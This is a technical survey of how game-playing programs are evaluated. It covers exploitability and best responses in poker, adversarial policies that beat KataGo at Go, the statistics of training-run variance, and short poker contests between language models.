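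The threshold is less strict than it sounds because, like the precision formula, it gives about an even chance of detecting a difference of exactly that size. The perfect opponent's lead over Cepheus would be statistically significant in about 46% of lifetimes of play. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 159 million hands, or 2.6 lifetimes. Correcting the winnings for luck, which this test doesn't do, would reduce the number of hands needed. Measuring the flaw doesn't require playing these hands, because the figure of 0.986 comes from an exact calculation.

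The researchers also used Cepheus as a near-perfect opponent for older programs. The table shows each program's result in these duplicate matches beside its exploitability, in mbb/hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
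| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The five Hyperborean programs lost less than a tenth as much to Cepheus as they would lose to a best response, since an equilibrium player doesn't profit from actions taken with the wrong frequencies. For the 2009 version, the developers solved a much finer abstraction in separate pieces, a technique with no guarantee for the real game. That version was 174 mbb/hand more exploitable than the previous year's, but it lost 3.6 mbb/hand less to Cepheus, a difference just short of significance. A developer who had only the match results would have seen a small improvement. The matches don't distinguish the last two programs either, although one is almost three times as exploitable as the other.

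### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em is far too large for the public-tree walk, so Lisý and Bowling proposed a cheaper method, local best response. It plays ordinary hands against the tested program, but with access to the program's strategy. On each hand, it works as follows:

1. At the deal, treat every pair of private cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
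2. After each action by the program, multiply the probability of each pair by the probability that the program takes that action with it, and rescale the results to add up to one.
3. Calculate the chance w of winning if nobody bets again, by dealing out every possible set of remaining public cards.
4. For each possible bet a, look up which holdings the program would fold. This gives the probability f of a fold and the chance w′ of winning against the holdings that remain.
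5. Compare the values of the options and choose the best. Folding counts as zero.

If P is the pot and c is the amount needed to call, the values are

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)\,c$$

$$U(\text{bet } a) = fP + (1-f)\,[\,w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\,]$$

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is no bet to call, and local best response has a weak hand that wins 20% of the time. Checking is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 big blinds. If the program being tested folds 60% of its hands to a bet of 10, and the weak hand wins only 10% of the time against the rest, betting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = 3.2 big blinds, so local best response bluffs.

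Lisý and Bowling played 50,000 pairs of duplicate hands in each test. They won more by checking and calling through the first two betting rounds and using local best response only in the last two. The table gives the winnings in mbb/hand with three sets of options, the first available in all four rounds and the others only in the last two.

| Program | Fold or call only | Also bet the pot or all chips | 56 bet sizes |
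|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 ± 68 | 4,040 ± 147 | 5,062 ± 152 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 ± 56 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,675 ± 152 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 ± 50 | 4,020 ± 115 | 3,763 ± 104 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 ± 47 | 2,597 ± 140 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Every program lost more than 3,180 mbb/hand with 97.5% confidence, over four times the 750 it would lose by folding every hand. Even an opponent that never bet or raised won at least 407 mbb/hand from each program. But when the top three programs of the 2016 competition, which included Slumbot and Act1, played each other, every match ended with a margin under 24 mbb/hand.

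Lisý and Bowling attribute most of these losses to the card buckets. The two Hyperborean programs lost over 4,700 mbb/hand to an opponent that used only bet sizes from the programs' own simplified games, so they never had to interpret an unfamiliar bet.

The winnings of local best response, like those of any opponent, are only a lower bound on exploitability. They can fall far short of it because the method looks one action ahead and ignores later betting. Against a program that always calls, a best response waits until all the cards are dealt and then bets everything if it is the favorite, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it put all its chips in as soon as it was a slight favorite. It won 49 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet.

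The lower bound from local best response can even be useless. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished all the cards but had learned only a few bet sizes. A full best response limited to those sizes wins 90 mbb/hand from the program, but local best response with the same limit lost 536 mbb/hand. When allowed 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403 mbb/hand, because the program responded badly to bet sizes it had not learned.

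For the same reason, we can't rank the programs with certainty from the table. Act1 lost less to local best response than Slumbot did, although it had lost to Slumbot in the competition. This may be another reversal, or local best response may have missed more of Act1's faults.

*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) applies the same method to no-limit hold'em, with the same wait until the last two rounds. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) instead trains opponents against a fixed program, Solly, which plays liar's poker. The trained opponents won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. These winnings, too, are only a lower bound on what a best response would win.

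### Earning more from weak opponents

A high exploitability may matter little in practice, because calculating a best response requires the whole strategy. Johanson and colleagues needed the cooperation of the programs' developers to do it, and local best response requires looking up what a program would do with hands it doesn't hold. An opponent at the table sees only the actions, and the cards in hands that reach a showdown. Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone without the strategy could win the full 135 mbb/hand from the least exploitable program of 2010. Provost and colleagues report that their near-equilibrium program beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion, by 194 mbb/hand, about a twentieth of what local best response won from the 2016 version.

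A strategy designed for weak opponents may also earn more. Between 2007 and 2009, versions of Polaris played heads-up limit hold'em for play money on a public website and won between 120 and 155 mbb/hand. Johanson and his colleagues then used a million of these hands to model the human players as one average opponent, and built a counter-strategy to that model. It won 341 ± 59 mbb/hand over 35,839 hands, although its buckets were much coarser than those of the 2008 Polaris. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since different people may have played each version, but the gap is too large to be due to luck in the cards.

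However, the gain depends on the opponents. Caen and colleagues point out that a best response to a wrong model can be highly exploitable. Similarly, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates strategies by exact exploitability because results against fixed opponents can reward brittle play.

A near-equilibrium strategy can still make a profit. Visitors to a website played about 3.6 million hands against Cepheus. To see how it did against the better players, Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each player's hands in half. They ranked the players by their results in the first half and measured Cepheus's winnings in the second, so that luck in the first half would not distort the result. Cepheus won 225 mbb/hand from the lowest fifth of players and 87 from the highest, which was still more than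 it won from any of the older programs.

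## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that loses to weak opponents

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than the best humans by the usual measures, but researchers trained an opponent that beats it in 97% of games and loses to beginners. A match can miss such a weakness even though no deal can favor one side in Go and a strong program wins almost every game. Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, and local best response relies on rules made for poker.

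In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. Connected stones form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. An opponent who fills the last liberty captures the group. The game ends when both players pass, and the player with more stones and surrounded points wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points called komi. A komi of 6.5 points prevents draws.

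KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program looks ahead from the most promising ones. Visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move, measure how much it searches.

### How many games a win-or-lose match needs

Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If a program wins a share p of its games, the standard deviation per game is

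$$s=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is never more than 0.5, its value at p = 50%. The tester therefore doesn't have to guess s from earlier matches, as in poker. By the precision formula, an interval of ±1 percentage point takes at most about 9,600 games. An 80% chance of telling a 51% player from a 50% player takes about 19,600.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, measured an edge of about this size in Legends of Code and Magic, a deck-building card game. Rubin fixed the number of games at 10,000 in advance. Rubin's program won 51.35% of them against ByteRL, the reigning champion program, with a 95% interval of 50.4% to 52.3%. After 1,000 games the interval would have been about ±3 points, too wide to show a lead this small.

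Rubin's program won about 56% of the games in which it moved first and 46.6% of the others, so a match with fixed seats would have given the wrong margin or even the wrong winner. Go players exchange colors for the same reason. A crude program that placed stones at random near the edge of the board won 45% of its games with White against KataGo without search, mostly because of komi, but almost never won with Black.

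Go has no cards, so the variation between games comes only from the programs' own random choices. Two programs that never randomize would play the same game every time they took the same colors, so the tester would have to vary the opening positions to learn anything more.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a small neural network, the adversary, against a fixed copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves in these games. It was rewarded for beating KataGo, rather than for beating a player like itself as in self-play.

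The adversary also looks ahead, using its own network to choose its future moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. The attacker needs a copy of KataGo to run, but not access to the network's weights.

A new adversary network that loses every game learns little about winning, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network, they increased KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits.

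The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo passed when it seemed far ahead, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The computer rules count doomed stones that human players would agree to remove, so KataGo lost.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. The change made KataGo slightly weaker. The protected version won 917 of 2,000 games against the original, which is 3.7 standard errors below half, although Wang and colleagues describe the two as about equally strong.

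Repeating the training against the protected version produced a second adversary with a different method. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The table shows its results against the original KataGo, with the adversary at 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Share of games won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
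| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–90% |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–83% |

(The intervals use Wilson's formula, because the ordinary one would have a width of zero after 1,000 wins in 1,000 games.)

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary's lead is so large that fifty games are enough to show it still has the advantage at this level of search. Fifty games are too few to show whether the last tenfold increase in search helped KataGo, because the difference of 10 percentage points in winning rate has a standard error of about 8.

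### Rings of stones

The second adversary wins by capturing one very large group. It first places a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them, and its surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then gradually encloses the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's network usually estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

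David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the liberties of a ring of stones several times, because information passes around the loop with no record of where it started. Such rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo almost never loses a game because of this error.

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. On KGS, an online Go server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public in a month and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which may have weakened its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have made much difference.

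People can also use the method. Another of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest program then on KGS. The expert also beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

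In ordinary play, even the best human needs a handicap against KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he planned to avoid fights in the second game and protect that lead. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Three games are weak evidence, because a player who wins only 30% of such games still wins a three-game match 22% of the time.

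A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the top programs by playing deliberately foolish moves, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his remarks but gives no match results.

### Why one rating cannot order a cycle

KataGo beats beginners, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners beat the adversary. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no set of ratings can fit all three.

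The Elo system, which chess and Go players use, gives each player one number. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the predicted share of games won is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

By this formula, a share of 97.3% means a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits per move, when the highest human rating was 3,845. If the adversary's rating were based only on its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it would be above 5,100.

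The estimate for KataGo itself depends on a chain of matches that starts with another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. That record implies only that its true winning rate against them is probably above 83%. The remaining links are games between programs, and using them requires assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by the corresponding margin.

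The adversary's results allow a test of that assumption. From games among KataGo's own networks, Wang and colleagues extrapolated that raising an earlier network's search from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, a factor of 50, adds about 834 points. If the same gain applied above 4,096 visits, the adversary would go from 620 points ahead at that setting to about 210 behind at 205,000 visits, where it would win about 23% of its games. It actually won 82% at a million visits. Extra search may add less at such high settings, but a slightly smaller gain could not explain so large a difference.

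Ratings from self-play can therefore overstate progress. When a new version plays its predecessors, the result shows how well it handles the positions such programs produce. If every version misjudges rings of stones and none of them tries to make one, the error causes no losses, and the rating keeps rising.

Cycles among the versions can also inflate the rating. Suppose each version beats the one before it in 75% of games, a gap of 191 rating points, but the fourth version plays exactly like the first. Ratings based only on matches between neighboring versions would put the fourth 572 points above the first, although a match between them would be even. A tester can catch this by playing each new version against all the old ones, but needs an outside opponent to find a weakness that all the versions share.

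Wang and colleagues discuss an argument that games like Go become less prone to cycles as players get stronger. That may hold among players who all try to play well, but the adversary's wins over KataGo show that it doesn't hold for an opponent trained against one program.

### Defenses against known opponents

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won 118 of 2,000 games against the new network without search, and none of 400 when the network used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by using rings. Its winning rate against the older KataGo fell from 97.3% to 56%, so it had partly specialized in beating the new one.

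Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- Wu's method, with more training on hand-picked positions.
- Nine rounds of training in which the researchers alternately improved an adversary and a version of KataGo.
- A program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's convolutional design caused the error.

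They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Share of games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these opponents except the one in the first row used rings. That one led KataGo to give up two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. Training that opponent took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

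The nine-round version beat all eight earlier adversaries, so a match against any of them would have made the problem look solved. A new opponent trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version still won 81% of games at 512 visits. The defenses did increase the computation needed for an attack, and most of the new opponents did worse when KataGo searched more.

Since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause. Playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a wider population of opponents, but this does not guarantee that the weakness will disappear. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player test in which trained opponents won about 94% of games against a program from such a population, called a league.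 *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's vulnerability to these attacks among the known flaws of programs trained by self-play.

### What a trained opponent shows about exploitability

The adversary is an approximate best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed training one as a general test. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary learning problem, and the opponent's winning rate gives the usual lower bound on exploitability. With payoffs of +1 and −1 and colors exchanged, winning 97.3% of games gives a winning rate of 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

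In Go, though, the bound alone is a poor measure of a program's quality, as in Schmid's comparison of two chess programs, because a perfect opponent would beat almost any program. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs before it wins. By this measure KataGo without search was weak, since the first adversary used only 0.13% of KataGo's training computation.

Timbers and colleagues checked the method in Leduc poker, where exact answers are available. A best response to a player who acts at random gains 4.74, summed over the two seats. The trained opponent reached 4.72 when it stored a separate value for every situation, and 4.07 when it used a neural network.

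In larger games the bound depends heavily on how much the adversary is trained. Wang and colleagues' second adversary won 65% of games against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits after training with 4.7% as much computation as KataGo, and 94% after 7.6%. Earlier, about 220 million steps into a run of 545 million, it consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games at 4,096 visits. A tester who had stopped there might have concluded that a moderate amount of search made KataGo safe.

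Failing to find a winning opponent is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Tseng and colleagues trained two opponents against the nine-round version of KataGo. One stopped improving at a 4% winning rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits, while the other won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, where KataGo is stronger. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' method found no way to beat a program that had trained for 100,000 steps or more, but Stockfish, a leading chess program, beat that program at every setting above level 5. The method probably failed because the opponent it trained never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

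Testers can reduce this risk but not remove it. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten opponents against each strategy and reports the highest result, since any of the ten gives a valid lower bound on the strategy's exploitability. Picking the highest of ten noisy results favors a lucky one, so the tester should measure the chosen opponent again in new games. *NashDreamer* also marks a search as too short if the trained opponent earns less against the strategy than the strategy earns against itself. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), on takeover auctions, first tries the trained opponent in smaller games on strategies whose exploitability is known, which shows how much it tends to miss.

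Trained attackers can reveal differences between programs that score about evenly against each other. Rubin trained attackers against ByteRL and against a version of the new program that had won 50.5% of its games with ByteRL. The attackers won about 90% of games against ByteRL but only 62% against the new program. The search settings differed between the match and the attacks, so the two programs may not have been equally strong during the attacks. The 62% is also only a lower bound on how often an attacker could win, and Rubin did not attack the stronger version that won the 10,000-game match.

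## Comparing training methods in Goofspiel and Battleship

The previous sections compared finished programs. Researchers who develop training methods want to know which method tends to produce better strategies, and comparing one program per method isn't enough to find out. Training starts from random numbers and uses random games, so each run of the same method produces a different strategy, and the winner of a match may have come from a lucky run.

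For *NashDreamer*, published in September 2026, Tomáš Holeček and Viliam Lisý ran each of five methods ten times and compared the resulting strategies by direct play and by exploitability. The two measures gave conflicting results in both of the large games they used.

### Two games and five methods

In Goofspiel, each player holds cards numbered from 1 to n, and prize cards with the same numbers turn up one at a time. Both players bid a card simultaneously, and the higher bid wins the prize. If the bids are equal, nobody gets it. The player with the larger prize total wins. Holeček and Lisý used a version in which the players learn who won each round but never see the opponent's bid. With five cards, a player in such a game can face 236,450 different situations, according to *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), so a computer can calculate exact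 exploitability, but it can't do so with thirteen cards.

In Battleship, each player secretly places ships on a grid. Every round, each player fires at one square of the other's grid and learns whether the shot hit a ship. Here the grid was 5 by 5, and each fleet had two ships of two squares and one of three.

The five methods build on two algorithms that learn by self-play:

- **RNaD** (regularized Nash dynamics) trained DeepNash, the Stratego program. It penalizes a strategy for moving away from a reference strategy, and updates the reference from time to time.
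- **RNaD with replay** also trains on stored games from earlier in the run.
- **MMD** (magnetic mirror descent) keeps the reference fixed at uniformly random play. It therefore settles near an equilibrium, not exactly on one.
- **NashDreamer with RNaD** and **NashDreamer with MMD** learn a model of the game from real games, use it to generate imagined games, and train on both.

NashDreamer is meant for settings where real games are hard to obtain, so every method trained on the same number, 30,000 batches of 64. After a warm-up, NashDreamer added 13 imagined games for each real one in thirteen-card Goofspiel and 28 in Battleship.

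### Results in direct play

The researchers saved each run's strategy after 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 batches. Each pairing of runs then played a million games in each seat, for a total of 20 million games per pair of methods, which implies that each run met one run of the other method. The table gives the share of games that an algorithm with NashDreamer won against the same algorithm without it, with two standard deviations over the training runs.

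| Match | 10,000 batches | 20,000 batches | 30,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, RNaD | 50.3 ± 1.6% | 49.9 ± 1.4% | 49.7 ± 1.3% |
| Goofspiel, MMD | 49.0 ± 1.8% | 48.6 ± 3.9% | 48.9 ± 1.4% |
| Battleship, RNaD | 66.7 ± 2.1% | 62.6 ± 1.2% | 56.7 ± 2.3% |
| Battleship, MMD | 61.5 ± 2.6% | 59.3 ± 1.8% | 56.5 ± 2.0% |

In Battleship, NashDreamer has a clear lead that shrinks as training continues, as expected if it mainly speeds up learning. In thirteen-card Goofspiel, NashDreamer shows no benefit in head-to-head play.

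### Results against trained opponents

Holeček and Lisý calculated exact NashConv, which combines both seats, in three smaller games. In tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, NashDreamer with RNaD reached plain RNaD's final NashConv after about a quarter as many real games. In five-card Goofspiel, the two reached about the same final NashConv, but NashDreamer needed far fewer real games. In Leduc poker, NashDreamer's default settings made RNaD worse because the learned model often confused the private cards.

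For thirteen-card Goofspiel and Battleship, the researchers trained opponents against each saved strategy, as others had done with KataGo. Each opponent trained for 3,000 steps, a tenth as many as the longest-trained strategies, and then played 100,000 games. The estimate adds up the best result of ten opponents in each seat. (After 100,000 games, the luck in picking the best of ten raises the sum by only about 0.01.)

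The next table shows these estimates after 30,000 batches, with two standard deviations over runs. It also shows each method's average share of games won against the other four.

| Method | Goofspiel: games won | Goofspiel: approximate NashConv | Battleship: games won | Battleship: approximate NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 42% | 0.732 ± 0.075 | 40% | 1.022 ± 0.150 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 41% | 0.763 ± 0.075 | 48% | 0.817 ± 0.161 |
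| RNaD | 58% | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 53% | 1.155 ± 0.183 |
| RNaD with replay | 52% | 0.499 ± 0.074 | 48% | 1.223 ± 0.120 |
| NashDreamer with RNaD | 57% | 0.168 ± 0.139 | 62% | 1.169 ± 0.256 |

In Goofspiel, RNaD scores about the same with and without NashDreamer, both when the two versions play each other and against the other methods. But the trained opponents gain twice as much from plain RNaD as from the NashDreamer version. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, they would win about 59% of their games against plain RNaD and 54% against the other version. With ten runs of each method, this difference is 3.7 standard errors.

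In Battleship, NashDreamer with RNaD beats every other method, and MMD loses to every other method. But trained opponents gain less against MMD, and least against NashDreamer with MMD.

Holeček and Lisý consider the approximate NashConv more reliable than the matches. They argue that direct play measures strength against a particular pool of opponents, not how hard a strategy is to exploit, so they treat the match tables as "evidence about pool performance alone". All five methods in the pool learned by self-play, and none trained to find another's weaknesses. The match results also contain no cycles, so a tester could rank all five methods from them and see no sign of a problem.

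Timbers and colleagues found a similar gap in smaller games. An equilibrium-finding algorithm won 0.72 per game from a learned strategy in Leduc poker and 0.655 in liar's dice, a bidding game with hidden dice. The strategy's NashConv was 4.46 in Leduc (2.23 per seat) and 1.53 in liar's dice (0.77 per seat). The algorithm therefore exploited most of the strategy's weakness in liar's dice but only about a third of it in Leduc.

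As with KataGo, a low figure can also mean that the search failed to find a strong opponent. Holeček and Lisý repeated the analysis with the average of the ten opponents instead of the best. In two of the ten Goofspiel runs of NashDreamer with RNaD, the average opponent earned less than the strategy earns against itself, so the opponents' training was too short. The best opponent earned at least that much in every case, and the order of the methods in Goofspiel was the same either way.

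### Variation between runs and variation between games

After 2 million games, the share of games won has a standard error of at most 0.035 percentage points. In Goofspiel, the results of the ten pairings between NashDreamer with RNaD and plain RNaD had a standard deviation of 0.65 points, about 18 times as large, so almost all of the variation comes from differences between training runs.

If every pairing uses a new run of each method, a simplified formula for the error of the average is

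$$\text{variance}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{games}}}{n}$$

Here k is the number of pairings and n is the total number of games. σ(runs) is the standard deviation of the true results across pairings. σ(games) is the standard deviation of a single game's result, which is at most 50 percentage points.

Suppose a team can do only five runs of each method, and σ(runs) is 2 points, about the highest value in the Goofspiel and Battleship matches above. The table shows the effect of playing more games.

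| Runs of each method (k) | Games in total (n) | Variance from runs | Variance from games | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1 million | 0.80 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 100 million | 0.80 | 0.000025 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

With five runs, the standard error can't fall below 2/√5, or 0.89 points. The multiplier for five values is 2.78, so the 95% interval is about ±2.5 points however many games the programs play. Ten runs and 10,000 games give a smaller error than five runs and 100 million games.

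Leaving out the variation between runs would have made the Goofspiel result look statistically significant. If the 20 million games were the only source of error, the standard error would be 0.011 percentage points, and the 49.7% for NashDreamer with RNaD would be 27 standard errors below 50%. With the variation between the ten pairings included, the standard error is about 0.21 percentage points, and the result is 1.5 standard errors below 50%.

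The smaller error is the right one for judging whether these ten strategies beat those ten, but it is of little use for predicting whether the method would win again if someone repeated the training.

The same calculation does show a difference for MMD. The ± figures describe the spread of single pairings, and the average of ten pairings has a standard error about a third as large. The 48.9% for NashDreamer with MMD is therefore about five standard errors below 50%. NashDreamer probably made MMD about one percentage point worse in direct play, although Holeček and Lisý describe this result as parity.

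### LAMIR: three runs against six

Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, compared methods with fewer runs. Their program, LAMIR, learns a simplified model of the game and uses it to look ahead before each move. To keep the model small, LAMIR groups similar situations, either by the player's legal actions (in Goofspiel, the cards still in hand) or by what an RNaD strategy would do in them.

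For each of three sizes of Goofspiel, the researchers trained each version of LAMIR three times and RNaD six times. They matched every LAMIR run with every RNaD run and played more than 100,000 games. The table gives LAMIR's share of games won.

| Basis for grouping | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal actions | 54.47 ± 0.25% | 60.68 ± 0.34% | 80.49 ± 0.26% |
| RNaD strategy | 61.60 ± 0.29% | 58.33 ± 0.27% | 61.80 ± 0.36% |

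Three runs against six make 18 pairings, but these aren't 18 independent results. If one LAMIR run is unusually strong, it raises the results of all six pairings it plays in. Suppose each pairing's true result is the overall average plus one deviation for the LAMIR run and one for the RNaD run, and both kinds of deviation have standard deviation σ. The average over all 18 pairings then has variance

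$$\frac{\sigma^2}{3}+\frac{\sigma^2}{6}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

If each of the 18 pairings used new runs, the variance would be 2σ²/18, or σ²/9. Treating the pairings as independent therefore understates the standard error by a factor of about 2.1, and the design provides as much information as four independent pairings.

Kubíček and Lisý label their ± figures as two-sigma error bars. These are about the size that 100,000 games alone would produce, so they probably leave out the variation between runs. If pairings varied by 2 points, as in the worked example, the standard error would be about 1 point instead of about 0.15. LAMIR's leads over RNaD would still be clear with this larger error, but the 2.4-point gap between the two kinds of grouping with 13 cards would not.

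The only opposing method here is RNaD, which chooses its moves without looking ahead, so the matches measure the benefit of computing during play as well as the quality of training. Kubíček and Lisý calculated exact exploitability only in small games, with ten runs. In those games, LAMIR was less exploitable than an RNaD strategy trained alongside it, provided that LAMIR could distinguish enough groups.

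They report only match results for the large games. Their exact calculations with four to six cards suggested that grouping by legal actions loses information that a player needs in the larger versions, yet this grouping won 80% of its games with 15 cards. The matches alone don't show whether it works better in large games than the small ones suggested or has a weakness that RNaD doesn't exploit.

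### NashPG: five runs and 1,024 games

In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a method that, like RNaD, updates its reference strategy during training, but improves the strategy with PPO, a widely used general-purpose learning algorithm. They ran each method five times. In four small games, they calculated exact exploitability. In three large games (liar's dice, 10-by-10 Battleship and no-limit hold'em), they trained a new opponent against each final strategy for 10,000 updates, and had NashPG play 1,024 games, with random seats, against each of four other methods.

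In Battleship, NashPG's average payoff was +0.107 ± 0.008 against RNaD and +0.004 ± 0.007 against MMD (± one standard deviation over the five runs). Yu and colleagues mark the lead over MMD as unreliable. But the ± figures look too small. With payoffs of +1 and −1, the standard error after 1,024 games is 1/√1,024, or 0.031, so the results should vary by about that much between runs even if all five produced equally good strategies. Either each match had more games than the description gives, or the five matches weren't independent, for example because they shared random numbers. The lead over RNaD is reliable either way, because it is more than three times 0.031.

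The hold'em results are hard to interpret. The payoff is a share of the starting stack of 100 big blinds, and NashPG won 0.111 against MMD. If a game is one hand, NashPG won 11 big blinds per hand, about 15 times what a player loses by folding every hand. Either a game consists of many hands or MMD played very badly. If it played that badly, beating it is weak evidence of skill.

Yu and colleagues found that the methods ranked in broadly the same order in the matches as against the trained opponents, which they take as some evidence that the trained opponents are informative. This differs from the Battleship result in *NashDreamer*, but NashPG played in every match, so the other four methods never played one another.

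| Study | Runs per method | Games per pair of methods | Pool of opponents | Evidence where exact exploitability is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NashDreamer* | 10 | 20 million | all five methods against one another | trained opponents and matches |
| Kubíček and Lisý | 3 for LAMIR, 6 for RNaD | over 100,000 | RNaD only | matches only |
| Yu and colleagues | 5 | 1,024 for each run | four methods, each against NashPG | trained opponents and matches |

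Evaluations commonly combine exact calculation for small games with matches for large ones. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls head-to-head performance the standard measure for large games and uses five runs per method.

Faster software can make exact exploitability calculations feasible for larger games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact exploitability calculations for five large games. Two of these, both board games with hidden moves, each have more than 20 million situations that a player can face. Using exact results from over 7,000 training runs, they found that several families of algorithms designed for games with hidden information did no better than generic methods such as PPO.

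## Language models at the poker table, 2025 and 2026

Trained game programs can play each other millions of times at almost no cost. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play more slowly. The tester describes each situation in text, and the model replies with an action. Every reply costs money, up to 38 cents for a single hand. The contests of 2025 and 2026 were therefore short, and luck could easily have changed the rankings in several of them.

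### PokerBattle: a lead of $3,050

In October 2025, PokerBattle.ai had nine language models play no-limit hold'em for several days, with blinds of $10 and $20. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that each model had a bankroll of $100,000 and the same initial prompt. OpenAI's o3 won $36,691, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and xAI's Grok won $28,796. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports that each model played 3,799 hands.

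The gap between first and second place was $3,050, or 152.5 big blinds, which is 4 bb/100. Its standard error is larger than that of a single player's result. The nine payoffs in a hand add up to zero, so if all have the same standard deviation s, the average correlation between two of them is −1/8. The difference between two players' payoffs then has variance

$$2s^2\left(1+\tfrac18\right)=2.25\,s^2$$

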